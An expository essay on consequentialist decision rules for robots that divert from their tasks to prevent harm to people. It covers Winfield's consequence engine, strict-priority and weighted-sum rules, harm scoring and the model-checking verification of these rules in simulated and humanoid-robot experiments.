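# Consequentialist decision rules for robots that leave their task to prevent harm to people

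## A robot with a task and a person in danger

Robots that move among people can sometimes prevent an accident they did not cause. Suppose a robot is crossing a floor towards its goal while a woman walks across the same floor towards a hole she cannot see. The robot's sensors detect both her and the hole, and its software predicts that she will fall in a few seconds. If the robot keeps to its route, it will arrive on time and she will fall. If it moves into her path, she will probably stop or swerve, but the robot will be late. Under a consequentialist decision rule, the robot compares the predicted results of its possible actions and leaves its task when doing so would prevent enough harm. Leaving the task is called a diversion, and the resulting delay, extra distance or missed deadline is the task cost. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) devised the hole case in *Towards an ethical robot* and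 tested it on small wheeled robots.

### Avoidance and rescue

A person near a robot can be in danger in two ways. In avoidance cases, the robot itself would hit her. In rescue cases, the danger comes from somewhere else and the robot could step in, as with the hole. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) includes another rescue case, a test question based on a hospital report. A three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the useful thing for a robot to do is tell the grandmother at once.

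Most mobile robots already have some protection based on avoidance. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the robot stops or steers away if that distance falls below a set limit. In the experiments in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), the humanoid robots halted whenever they came within half a metre of each other. This stop ran separately from the software that made the ethical choices.

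Collision avoidance does not protect the woman from the hole, because it tracks the robot's distance from obstacles and not her distance from the hole. Stopping removes most of the danger when the robot is the threat, but here it leaves her in the same danger as before. Collision avoidance can even work against her, because the robot may only be able to help by coming close enough to block her path, and the mechanism is designed to keep it away.

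Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes a predictive architecture that served for both avoidance and rescue. In one experiment, a robot had to reach the end of a corridor in which five other robots were moving about. It simulated where they would go and kept all of them outside its safety radius, though this made its path slightly longer. In other experiments, a robot with the same architecture left its path to intercept a proxy human, a second robot standing in for a person, and then went on to its own goal. The two kinds of experiment differed in whose outcome the software took into account. Winfield had already sketched this step in a talk that he summarised on the robotics news site Robohub, in *Ethical robots* (2013). The robot first tests its next possible actions in simulation and suppresses those that are unsafe. The designer then extends the same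 test to a nearby human and has the robot look for the actions that would minimise harm to that person. He thought the extension was surprisingly easy architecturally, but expected serious technical difficulties in making it work.

Later research has kept the two situations apart, though not always under these names. *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models spot hazards in homes, divides earlier work into studies of whether a robot or other embodied agent behaves safely (e.g. by refusing a hazardous instruction) and studies that use such agents against dangers to people, such as fire and flood. Jindal and colleagues tested a skill that only rescue requires. They showed AI models 287 generated videos of five to ten seconds, in which a safe scene turns unsafe, and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could still have prevented the injury. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro differed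 from the human raters by about 0.75 seconds on average, and by no more than half a second in 56% of the videos. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers roughly a metre in 0.75 seconds, which could take someone near a hole over its edge. No robot moved in this test, so it measured only how well the models recognise when to act.

### Asimov's First Law

The idea that a robot must rescue people, as well as avoid hurting them, comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942) set out three laws for robots. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The inaction clause creates a duty of rescue and treats allowing harm like doing harm, a step that moral philosophers dispute. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself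 unless that conflicts with the other two. Since a robot's task usually comes as an order, the laws rank rescue above the task, and the task above the robot's own survival.

Vanderelst and Winfield programmed these laws into robots because the laws deal directly with how robots should behave towards people, which a general theory such as utilitarianism does not. The laws also yield testable predictions. If the First Law outranks the Second, a robot ordered to go to one place should still break off when a person elsewhere is heading for danger. Vanderelst and Winfield did not put the laws forward as a serious code, and they acknowledged that fiction might look like an odd starting point and that the laws can conflict. Winfield and colleagues, who also programmed the laws into a robot, remarked that nobody had seriously proposed that real robots should obey them, and did not claim that an ethicist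 would accept their robot as ethical in any formal sense.

Other papers use the laws similarly. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a program that compares a robot's candidate tasks in pairs and, under the First Law, ranks higher the one that keeps the person further from danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) opens with *Runaround* as a story about the tension between safety and performance, then looks for better rules, written in ordinary language. All of this work uses the laws as a short, familiar ordering of priorities for checking a robot's behaviour. Passing the check shows that the robot's designers can implement such an ordering, but not that the ordering is good.

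### What makes a rule consequentialist

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, a consequentialist about acts holds that an act's results, or those of something connected with it such as its motive, settle whether it is right, and nothing else does. Similarly, a robot's decision rule is consequentialist if it ranks the available actions only by their predicted outcomes.

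Philosophers disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on its actual consequences or on those that were foreseeable or likely. A robot cannot know the actual consequences when it chooses, so its rule must use predicted ones. It may therefore follow its rule perfectly and still leave its task needlessly, e.g. because the woman had already noticed the hole.

The words "nothing else" also matter, because they exclude the past. On the classic utilitarian view, breaking a promise can be wrong only because of its effects on other people. Similarly, an order given to a robot an hour ago has no weight of its own. The harm from delivering medicine late counts, and the inconvenience of a late parcel may count too, but the assignment itself does not. Much of the resistance to consequentialist rules for robots starts from this point.

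Utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, adds up the good and the bad in each outcome and picks the highest total, but a consequentialist theory need not add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory that treats violations of rights as worse than any amount of other loss, so that no gain in happiness could justify one. Likewise, a rule that always puts human safety ahead of the task can be as consequentialist as one that weighs the two against each other. A rule that excludes certain actions whatever their outcome is consequentialist only in how it chooses among the remaining actions.

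In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reported the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper's view of how ethical such a robot is. She thought most moral philosophers would give consequences at least some weight, so the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, without any claim that it picks the right action all things considered. That seems fair. Winfield added a practical argument that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, but he overstated the difficulty of the alternative when he said it is much harder to see how one would build a robot with deontological ethics, i.e., an ethics of duties and prohibitions. Two years later, he and Vanderelst wrote that existing designs for ethical robots use logic to check behaviour against fixed constraints. More recently, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, programmed both kinds of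 agent for the same simulated search-and-rescue task. Their deontological agent replaces its next move with one that keeps it out of a hazard zone, if such a move exists.

### The simulate-and-choose loop

The consequence engine is the part of the robot that simulates each possible next action and predicts the outcome for the robot and the people near it. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it, and it can block or replace the controller's next move based on its predictions. The engine's cycle has five steps.

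**Listing the actions.** The robot cannot simulate everything it might do, so its software draws up a short list of actions. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, the software used the direction of the proxy human's gaze to predict which of two places the proxy was heading for. It then listed both places and three points along the path to the predicted one, and removed any point that the robot could not reach first. Arguments about robot ethics give this step little attention. It perhaps deserves more, because if the list contains only ways of reaching the goal, any rule for choosing among them will produce a rescue only by luck.

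The consequence engine simulates each action on the list using a model of the robot, its surroundings and the people in them. The model of a person can be very crude, assuming only that she keeps walking in a straight line at her present speed unless something blocks her. The prediction horizon is how far ahead the simulation runs. A longer horizon reveals danger earlier but takes more computing time. The simulator that Winfield and colleagues used ran about 600 times faster than real time, and their robot refreshed its predictions every half-second. It could therefore simulate 300 seconds per cycle, enough to test 30 actions with a 10-second horizon or 15 with a 20-second horizon. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, still give 30 actions, 10 seconds and half a second as the typical figures for their consequence engine.

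Each predicted outcome receives a harm score, a number for how badly it affects someone. Winfield and colleagues suggested 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fatal fall. The scores for the robot and the woman near the hole, with four possible actions, are as follows.

| Robot's action | Harm score, robot | Harm score, woman | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe; she falls |
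| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into her before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe; she falls |

The two actions that keep the robot from harm, one of which is standing still, both let her fall. The only action that keeps her out of the hole leads to a collision. The numbers are illustrative, and the table has no column for how much each action sets back the task, which a rule that weighs the task against harm would also need.

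A robot that can move to many different points needs a formula in place of a hand-made table. Vanderelst and Winfield computed a safety level between 0 and 1, on which (unlike the harm score) high is good, from the distance *d* in metres between the person's predicted final position and the danger:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The formula gives about 0.92 at half a metre from the danger, 0.5 at a quarter of a metre, and about 0.08 at the dangerous spot. They chose the two constants arbitrarily and reported that other values gave qualitatively similar results. The formula uses only the person's final position, so someone who brushed past the danger on her way to a safe place would count as safe.

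The decision rule chooses an action based on the scores and, in some versions, how much each action would set back the task. The earlier steps are forecasting, except for the scoring, which also involves a judgement about how bad one injury is compared with another. A rule based only on the robot's own column in the table would have it go left or stand still, while a rule that put the woman's column first would send it right.

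The robot starts the chosen action, then repeats the cycle with fresh sensor readings, every half-second on the wheeled robots and about once a second on the humanoid ones. The repetition makes up for much of the model's crudeness. If the woman turns, the next forecast starts from her new heading, and once she is out of danger the robot can go back to its task.

### Four views and four disputes

Designers and critics disagree about how the robot should choose what to do. Under a strict priority rule, the robot finds the actions that are best for people and considers the task only when choosing among them. Under a weighted-sum rule, it combines setbacks to the task and weighted harm into one score and picks the action with the best total, much as the utilitarian agent of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues weighs rescues against deaths, exposure to hazards and time. Under a constrained rule, the robot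 weighs consequences only among actions that break no prohibition or commitment. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' "dutiful" agent, for instance, goes after an extra victim only when it can still rescue the one its user assigned. Some critics think nobody should build such rules into robots at all.

Four further disputes arise under all of these views. The most basic is whether a robot can reliably rescue even one person, given what it can sense and how fast it can move. When two people need help at once, a robot that reconsiders every half-second may switch between them until it is too late to help either, a failure known as dithering. Sometimes no available action will prevent harm, and it is unclear who should bear it. Almost anyone crossing a room runs some risk, so a designer has to decide how small a risk must be for the robot to ignore it.

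## The view that human safety always comes before the task

Under a strict priority rule, no task justifies leaving a person in danger that the robot could prevent. The task matters only when several actions are equally safe for people. A hospital robot delivering clean linen would stop to prevent a fall, and so would one delivering blood for a transfusion, unless its consequence engine also predicted how the delay would affect the patient.

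### The case for a fixed order

If human safety always comes before the task, the designer only has to rank the possible outcomes for a person by how bad they are. Weighing safety against the task would also require a figure for how many minutes of delay are as bad as a sprained wrist, and it is hard to see where anyone would get one. In the case of the woman walking towards the hole, the designer could replace the harm scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall with 1 and 2, or with 1 and 1,000, and the robot would do the same thing. The sizes of the scores matter only when the rule adds harms together, such as harms to several people.

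People can also read such a rule and predict what the robot will do. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, thought this especially important for ethical choices. A driver may put up with a strange satnav route without an explanation, but is less likely to accept an unexplained violation of privacy.

Finally, a fixed order suits formal verification, i.e. a mathematical check that a program always has some stated property. The usual method here is model checking, in which a program searches every state that a model of the system can reach for one where the property fails. When a robot compares two actions by priority, the result can only be better, worse or equal, so the checker can try all three. Arbitrary numerical scores tend to make the number of states infinite, or at least very large. This was one reason why Bremner, Dennis and colleagues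 (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, dropped the single score used by an earlier robot.

The arguments from readability and proof support any explicit rule, so only the argument about exchange rates favours strict priority in particular. Dennis and Fisher describe two systems that use other explicit rules and share these advantages. GenEth, which learns from the judgements of professional ethicists, compares two actions on several ethical features and weighs the size of the differences, yet it can still output the reason for its preference. ETHAN, a system for unmanned aircraft, ranks ethical principles differently in different contexts, but its designers still applied model checking to it.

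### The rule of 2014

Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, wrote the rule for the hole case as a single IF-THEN-ELSE statement. It has two branches, which one might call the default branch and the rescue branch:

- Default: if the person is "equally safe" under all the robot's actions, output the safe actions.
- Rescue: otherwise, output the action or actions with the least unsafe outcome for the person.

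The rule returns a set of actions, and the robot's ordinary controller picks one of them. The task is not part of the rule, so it can influence the choice only through the controller.

*Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) scored the woman at 10 for every action except bumping into her, which scores 4, so the rescue branch applies and the robot goes right. Going left or standing still would have been safer for the robot, but the rescue branch does not use the robot's own scores.

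Taken alone, the clause of Asimov's First Law against injuring a human being would forbid this collision. Winfield accepted that his robot would normally avoid hitting people but would sometimes compromise on this to keep someone from coming to harm. Whether it is acceptable to injure someone slightly to protect her is a moral question, and the rule settles it by treating the collision and the fall as different amounts of the same kind of harm.

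The default branch gives an odd result when the robot is too far away to reach the woman in time. She scores 10 whatever the robot does, so she counts as equally safe under every action, even though she will be harmed under all of them. The rule then outputs the actions that are safe for the robot, and the controller takes it on towards its goal as if nobody were in danger.

If nothing the robot does can help her, a consequentialist can hardly object to its carrying on, since being late as well would achieve nothing. But equal scores do not prove that nothing can help. The list of actions may have left out shouting a warning or calling a nurse, or the scale may give a fall of one metre and a fall of three metres the same 10. The forecast may also be slightly wrong, and a robot that heads off to the left will be further away when the next forecast shows that there was time after all. A designer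 could add a third branch for cases in which every outcome is bad, where the robot summons help and stays close.

The rescue branch never takes the robot's own safety into account, even to break a tie. Suppose the robot has a fifth possible action, which is to block the woman from the edge of the hole and fall in itself. She scores 4, as in the ordinary collision, and the robot scores 10. Both ways of blocking her are the least unsafe for her, so the rule outputs both. If the edge is nearer the goal, a controller that considers only the goal will choose that action and wreck the robot for no benefit to anyone. Winfield thought that the rule also appeared to match Asimov's Third Law, on self-protection, but this is true only of the default branch.

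### A filter for each party

The robots of 2014 used a weighted sum rather than this rule. Their software scored each action on several measures, including closeness to the goal and danger to a person, and chose the action with the highest weighted total, according to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015). With the weights used, serious danger to a person would still rule out an action. Dennis and Fisher say that Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid robots also used a weighted sum. These robots' successful rescues are therefore evidence about the simulate-and-choose loop, and only indirectly about a strict priority rule.

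Dennis and colleagues turned the written rule into a formal one. The designer supplies a precedence order over the parties, e.g. humans first and robots after them, and a number for the severity of each kind of outcome. For a party *p* and an action *a*, let H(*p*, *a*) be the sum of the severities of everything that the simulation predicts will happen to *p* under *a*. The filter for *p* then takes a set of actions *A* and keeps the ones with the lowest sum:

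keep(*p*, *A*) = { *a* in *A* : H(*p*, *a*) ≤ H(*p*, *b*) for every *b* in *A* }

The consequence engine first applies the filter for humans to all available actions, then applies the filter for robots to the actions that pass. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. Later steps cannot restore an action that an earlier filter has removed.

The table shows how this works in the three situations described above.

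| Situation | Kept by the filter for the woman | Kept by the filter for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The four actions of 2014 | Ahead and right | Ahead and right |
| The robot is too far away to reach her | All four | All except straight ahead, where it would fall in |
| There is a fifth action: blocking her from the edge and falling in | Ahead and right; blocking from the edge | Ahead and right |

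The formal version fixes the gap in the rescue branch by using the robot's own safety to break the tie. It doesn't change the outcome when the woman will suffer the same harm whatever the robot does. In that case, the filter for the woman removes no actions, the filter for the robot removes only the action that would harm the robot, and the robot chooses among the remaining actions by distance to the goal.

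The order can also require the robot to sacrifice itself to avoid a minor collision. If one action would bump gently into a person and the only alternative would drop the robot into the hole, the filter for humans removes the bump and the robot is destroyed. Dennis and colleagues recognised that their language could not express an exception for particularly bad outcomes to the robot, such as letting it come "too close" to a person to avoid its own destruction. A defender of strict priority might reply that robots, unlike people, can be replaced, but the rule does not account for the people a robot could have helped had it not been destroyed.

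### The five-by-five grid

To check the formal rule, Dennis and colleagues needed a world with a finite number of states, so they replaced the laboratory floor with a simulated five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side, and the goal was placed where the robot could not reach it in one move. At each step the robot could travel in a straight line to any square, while each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

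The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, but it could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole. They sometimes did, because in several situations the hole lay on the straight line between the robot and the human who needed help, and the robot would have fallen in first. Dennis and colleagues then proved a weaker property for each of the two humans: whenever the robot registered that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that human did not fall in.

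They also computed probabilities with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Human 1 never fell into the hole, while Human 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875.

The rule ranked the two humans equally, so the difference must have another cause. Neither human appeared to be in danger until one of them had moved, so on the robot's first turn every safe action was equally good for people. The robot therefore used its last criterion, distance to the goal, which always sent it to the same far corner. Whenever both humans then headed for the hole, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. Dennis and colleagues called this an artefact of their set-up and noted that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among safe squares equally far from the hole.

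The figure of 0.71875 is a poor guide to how real robots would perform, because they cannot cross a room in one step. But its cause is not limited to grids. A strict priority rule protects people only against dangers that the engine has already predicted. Until then, the robot goes where its task requires, and it may end up somewhere from which it can no longer help. Dennis and colleagues listed a related limitation of their engine, which simulates a single action and cannot detect when that action will lead to a situation with only bad options. Predicting further ahead would help, as would assigning some value to staying within reach of people.

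A separate proof covered the consequence engine alone, without a grid. The model checker gave the engine four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. For all 65,536 possible inputs, if the engine selected an action that put the human in the hole, every other action would have done so too. If it selected an action that put the robot in the hole, every alternative involved the human in the hole, the robot in the hole or the human in a collision. The engine therefore followed the intended order, which requires a robot to destroy itself if that is the only way to keep a human from being bumped.

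### The humanoid robots of 2019

Bremner and colleagues put a rule of this kind into a physical robot. They again used Asimov's laws as the test code. The robot's software compares two candidate tasks on one measure after another and stops at the first one on which they differ:

1. how far the person stays from danger;
2. how close the robot gets to the objective that a human has ordered;
3. how far the robot stays from danger;
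4. the robot's walking distance if the person is close to danger, or otherwise its waiting time at the point where it will meet her.

The fourth measure is a practical addition, since walking carries a risk of falling and a robot that arrives early has some margin if the forecast was wrong. The ranking also differs from the one in the grid study, where the robot's own safety came before its goal. Here, as in Asimov's laws, obeying a human comes before the robot's own safety.

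Each of the first three measures has a threshold. For example, if two tasks both keep the person more than 1.5 metres from the danger, the robot treats them as equal and moves on to the next measure. Without thresholds, a millimetre's difference in predicted distance would override all later measures, and small sensor errors could change the robot's behaviour.

The thresholds make the rule workable, but they also weaken the claim that it needs no exchange rate. Somebody has to decide that 1.5 metres is far enough, and beyond that distance no further gain in the person's safety can outweigh an order. Bremner and colleagues acknowledged that the robot's ethics lie partly in the thresholds, and that a high threshold for danger to the robot could make it more likely to protect itself. They argued that labelled thresholds at least let people inspect these judgements.

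The rule can only choose from the tasks on its list. In 2014, Winfield and colleagues dealt with this by having the engine evaluate every square of a small arena, which would be impractical in a larger space. Bremner and colleagues instead gave the robot a planner that adds three rescue tasks if every task from the ordinary controller would leave the person too close to danger. One sends the robot to the earliest point on the person's predicted path that it can reach first, and the other two send it to evenly spaced points further along the path. Bremner and colleagues admitted that this method does not generalise well, since it assumes that standing in someone's way is the right kind of help.

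The trials used two NAO robots, small humanoids, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. One acted as the ethical robot and the other as the proxy human. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe. Four cameras tracked the robots. The ethical robot walked at about 4 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the proxy.

| Trial | Proxy human | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, without an order | Went to B |
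| Obedience | Stood still | A, on the proxy's order | Went to A |
| Rescue | Walked towards A | B, without an order | Intercepted the proxy, then went to B |
| Rescue against an order | Walked towards A | A, on the proxy's order | Intercepted the proxy, then went to A |
| Rescue with the fourth measure switched on | Walked towards A | B, without an order | Intercepted the proxy closer to A, then went to B |

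In the plain rescue trial, the robot compared five options: the two objects and the planner's three points. Both objects and the furthest point would have let the proxy come too close to A. The other two points kept the proxy far enough away, and the robot chose between them by picking the one that was safer for itself, a tie-break that the 2014 rule lacked.

In the last trial, Bremner and colleagues lowered the danger thresholds to one metre so that the fourth measure could affect the robot's choice. With these thresholds, two of the planner's points counted as safe for both robots, and the robot chose the one with the longer wait, although this let the proxy walk much closer to the danger. The robot also arrived early enough to stand directly in the proxy's path, whereas in the earlier rescues it had come in from the side.

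Each row reports a single demonstration, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several runs with the same settings. The robot's choices followed the order in these trials, and readers can confirm this from the log of its comparisons at every step. Bremner and colleagues give no success rate, so the trials do not show how often such a robot would reach a person in time.

### What the proof covers

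Bremner and colleagues then verified the part of the software that chooses the robot's task. A program translated its Python code into a model, and the model checker supplied every possible combination of inputs. They checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws. If the robot selects a task that puts the person in significant danger, the alternative must put her in greater danger. If it selects a task that takes it further from an objective it was ordered to reach, the alternative must be worse for the person. If it selects a task that is more dangerous for itself, the alternative must either be worse for the person or take the robot further from the ordered objective.

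With two candidate tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and each proof took less than a minute on a desktop computer. With three, Bremner and colleagues stopped the checker after a week without a result. They then excluded inputs that could not occur, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. The model still had 1,708,076 states and each proof took between 64 and 77 hours, but all three properties held, and so did a fourth, that the robot always ends up selecting some task.

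Bremner and colleagues thought three tasks were enough for the proof because the planner adds three, but the robot in the rescue trial chose among five. The same comparison code handles any number of tasks, so an error that appears only with five seems unlikely, but the proof does not rule it out. In the supplementary material, they argue informally that real distances and times cannot produce circular rankings. They also assume that no two tasks ever have exactly the same value on a measure, and leave removing that assumption to further work. Tasks would tie in this way if a woman were equally doomed whatever the robot did.

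Verification has a more basic limit, which a faster computer would not remove. The proof covers the choice the robot makes given its beliefs, the programmers' term for the information it holds about its surroundings, but not whether those beliefs are true. Bremner and colleagues write that verification can show that an agent's "actions are taken for the right reasons", but not that it always does the right thing. In their trials, the robot correctly assumed that the proxy walked in a straight line, was heading for one of the objects and did not know which of them was dangerous. These assumptions would not all hold for a woman who walks up to the hole to read the warning sign beside it, but a fully verified robot would still block her way.

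*Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation that produced this kind of error. A robot and a simulated human moved one square at a time on a 15 by 15 grid, part of which was lava. The robot did not know where the human was going, and judged the danger from the direction the human was facing and the distance to the lava. In one version, the human's path ran close to the lava without touching it, but the robot tried to stop the human anyway. The robot could also miss a real danger, since a human who zigzagged could reach the lava without facing it.

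Bremner and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to run a monitor while the robot is working that reacts when an assumption used in the proof doesn't hold. The monitor could detect that the robot is outside the conditions under which its designers verified it, but it could not determine what the woman intends.

Alvarez and colleagues remarked that the needless intervention did not break the First Law. It would not break a strict priority rule either, because the robot predicted an injury and acted to prevent it, and the delay to both of them did not affect the decision. A designer who wants fewer such interventions can improve the forecasts or decide how probable an injury must be before it counts. The designer cannot make the robot more reluctant to leave an important task, because under a strict priority rule, the task's importance does not affect whether the robot leaves it.

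## The view that task and harm belong on one scale

Under a weighted-sum rule, the designer expresses harm in the same unit as the setback to the task, e.g. seconds of delay, and the robot takes the action with the lowest total of the two. A robot carrying blood for a transfusion can therefore be harder to divert than one carrying clean linen.

### The case for weighing the task

Most tasks matter to somebody. When a robot is delivering blood to a patient, a consequence engine that looks ten seconds ahead cannot predict how a delay will affect him. As a crude substitute for that prediction, the designer can set a high task cost for urgent deliveries in advance. If the task cost is too low, the robot may neglect its task. In a search-and-rescue simulation, the utilitarian agent of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues rescued many more victims than an agent that pursued only its assignment, but it completed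 its assigned rescue least often.

Letting a robot move among people also means accepting some risk. A robot in a corridor might bump someone, and it can eliminate that risk only by staying out of the corridor. A rule that gives safety strict priority over the task, applied to exact probabilities, would make the robot take an hour's detour to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a bump. Thresholds like those of Bremner and colleagues avoid this, but using them already means giving up some safety for the task, at a rate nobody has specified.

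If the designer writes the rate down, other people can dispute it. A nurse who reads that the robot will accept 150 seconds of delay to prevent one point of harm can say that this is too little. The claim to openness is most convincing for a rule with a single weight in a familiar unit, and it weakens as the number of weights grows. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) describes a cost function that adds up penalties for slow or unfinished tasks, idle workers, wrong assignments and too little distance between human and robot. Anyone who objects to the balance between speed and distance first has to separate out the other terms. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider such sums harder to interpret and diagnose than ranked rules. According to *Lexicographic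 Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), weighted sums are widely used in planning a vehicle's movements, but the weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

### The diversion threshold

With a single weight *w*, the rule is short:

divert if *w* × (expected harm prevented) > task cost

The robot calculates the expected harm of an action by multiplying each possible harm score by its probability and adding the results. The harm prevented is the expected harm of carrying on minus the expected harm of diverting. The weight is the number of seconds of delay the robot will accept to prevent one point of harm.

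Suppose a robot can drive straight past a man unloading a trolley, with a 5% chance of a low-speed collision, or take a detour that adds 20 seconds and removes the risk. The collision scores 4 for harm, so the expected harm is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. The robot takes the detour only if 0.2*w* is more than 20, which means the weight *w* must exceed 100 seconds per point.

With a weight of 150, the weighted harm is 30 and the robot takes the detour. If the chance of a collision falls to 3%, the expected harm is 0.12 points and the weighted harm is 18, so the robot drives on. The robot takes the detour only when the chance of a collision is above 20 / (150 × 4), or about 3.3%. If the robot is carrying blood and the designer counts each second of delay double, the detour counts as 40 and the threshold rises to about 6.7%. The robot now drives on at 5%, which exposes the man with the trolley to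 extra risk for the patient's benefit.

The same rule covers rescues. If the robot bumps into the woman before she reaches the hole, her harm score falls from 10 to 4. If both outcomes are certain, the robot prevents 6 points of harm and will accept a delay of up to 900 seconds (15 minutes).

That figure shows a problem with the harm scores. On the scale of Winfield and colleagues, a fatal fall scores 10, so a robot with a weight of 150 would let someone die to avoid being 26 minutes late. This is partly due to the weight, but the scale also makes a death only two and a half times as bad as a low-speed collision. Unlike a strict priority rule for one person, a weighted-sum rule depends on the gaps between the scores, so its designer has to justify them. Scoring the fatal fall at 10,000 would raise the acceptable delay to about 17 days without changing how the robot responds to small bumps.

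### How the experimental robots scored their actions

The wheeled robot of 2014 added up potential functions. A potential function gives every point on the floor a value, and the robot moves towards better values as a ball rolls downhill. One function pulled the robot towards the goal, based on its distance from it. Another was zero unless the simulation predicted danger to another robot, in which case it added a stronger pull towards that robot. The software evaluated the sum at a grid of six by five points covering a square metre around the hole and the goal. Separate logic took account of the predicted danger to each robot.

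The stronger pull rewarded closeness to the proxy human, which is only a stand-in for harm prevented. Winfield and colleagues thought this pull was not strictly necessary but found that it made the robot react much faster. They described its strength only relative to the goal's pull. That relative strength was enough to produce rescues, but it doesn't show how much delay the robot would accept to prevent a given amount of harm.

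The humanoid robot of Vanderelst and Winfield used an evaluation function with no term for time or distance travelled. It had three ingredients:

- the person's safety level, from the distance formula;
- the robot's own safety, from the same formula;
- obedience, which is 1 if the action carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order.

An action's score is simply the person's predicted safety when that is 0.75 or less, which corresponds to about 36 centimetres or less from the danger. Above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on obedience, and disobeying lowers the score by more than the robot could raise it by keeping itself safe. The ethical software imposes the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which stops small measurement errors from making the robot switch between actions.

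An earlier version, in *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), shows more plainly how adding and ranking can work together. If nobody has given an order and the person's safety is above 0.75, the total is her safety plus the robot's. Otherwise, the total is her safety alone. Three possible actions, with invented distances, would score as follows.

| Person's distance from danger | Robot's distance from danger | Person's safety | Robot's safety | Total |
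|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.79 |
| 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The robot chooses the middle row, which leaves the person 10 centimetres closer to the danger than necessary, because the gain in its own safety is larger. It cannot trade away any more of her safety. An action that leaves her below the line scores at most 0.75, and when the robot has no order, any action that leaves her above the line scores more. The function therefore gives her safety priority up to the line and weighs it against the robot's beyond that. Neither version accounts for the urgency of a task, so the trials of this robot cannot show how well a trade-off between harm and delay would work.

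### When a large weight gives strict priority

A weighted-sum rule can make the same choices as a strict priority rule if its weight on harm is large enough, provided that outcomes are certain, the task cost has a ceiling *C*, and any two different amounts of harm differ by at least *δ*. Any weight *w* above *C*/*δ* is large enough. If one action causes less harm than another, its weighted harm is lower by at least *wδ*, which is more than *C*, so no saving in task cost can outweigh it. If both cause the same harm, the rule chooses the one with the lower task cost.

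Suppose a diversion can never delay the robot by more than 600 seconds, perhaps because another robot then takes over the delivery. With one person and possible harm scores of 0, 4 and 10, the smallest difference between scores is 4, so any weight on harm above 600 / 4 = 150 gives the same decisions as strict priority. With several people, the smallest difference can be lower. Three low-speed collisions score 12 in total and one fatal fall scores 10, a difference of 2, so the weight has to exceed 600 / 2 = 300.

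Mathematicians have long used this result. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) calls it well known for linear programs, in which the objectives and the limits on the options are all linear. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) applies it to planning that puts the amount of repair work done ahead of vehicle and staff costs. The weight is one plus the result of dividing an upper bound on the extra cost by the largest number of minutes that divides every job length exactly. Such weights are often large enough to cause rounding errors. The paper also offers a method that optimises the two goals one after the other.

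The equivalence fails when harm is uncertain. With a weight of 160, the robot in the example would never accept a certain collision to save time. But it would drive past the man with the trolley at a 3% risk of collision, because the weighted expected harm is 160 × 0.12 = 19.2, which is less than the detour's penalty of 20. If low-speed collisions were the only harm and the robot rounded probabilities to whole percentages, the smallest difference in expected harm would be 0.04 points, and the weight would have to exceed 15,000. Finer probabilities would require larger weights, without limit.

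Continuous movement causes similar trouble, because there may be no smallest change in a robot's distance from a person. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) notes that a finite weighted sum allows trade-offs between levels of priority, except in special settings such as a discrete set of options with linear objectives. Whether a finite weight can keep the robot out of a person's safety zone can depend on the form of the penalty. Suppose the robot saves *k* seconds for every metre it cuts into the zone. If the penalty is *w* times the intrusion *x*, any weight above *k* keeps the robot out. If the penalty is *w* times *x*², the robot does best by intruding *k*/(2*w*) metres, which shrinks as the weight grows but is never zero for any finite weight.

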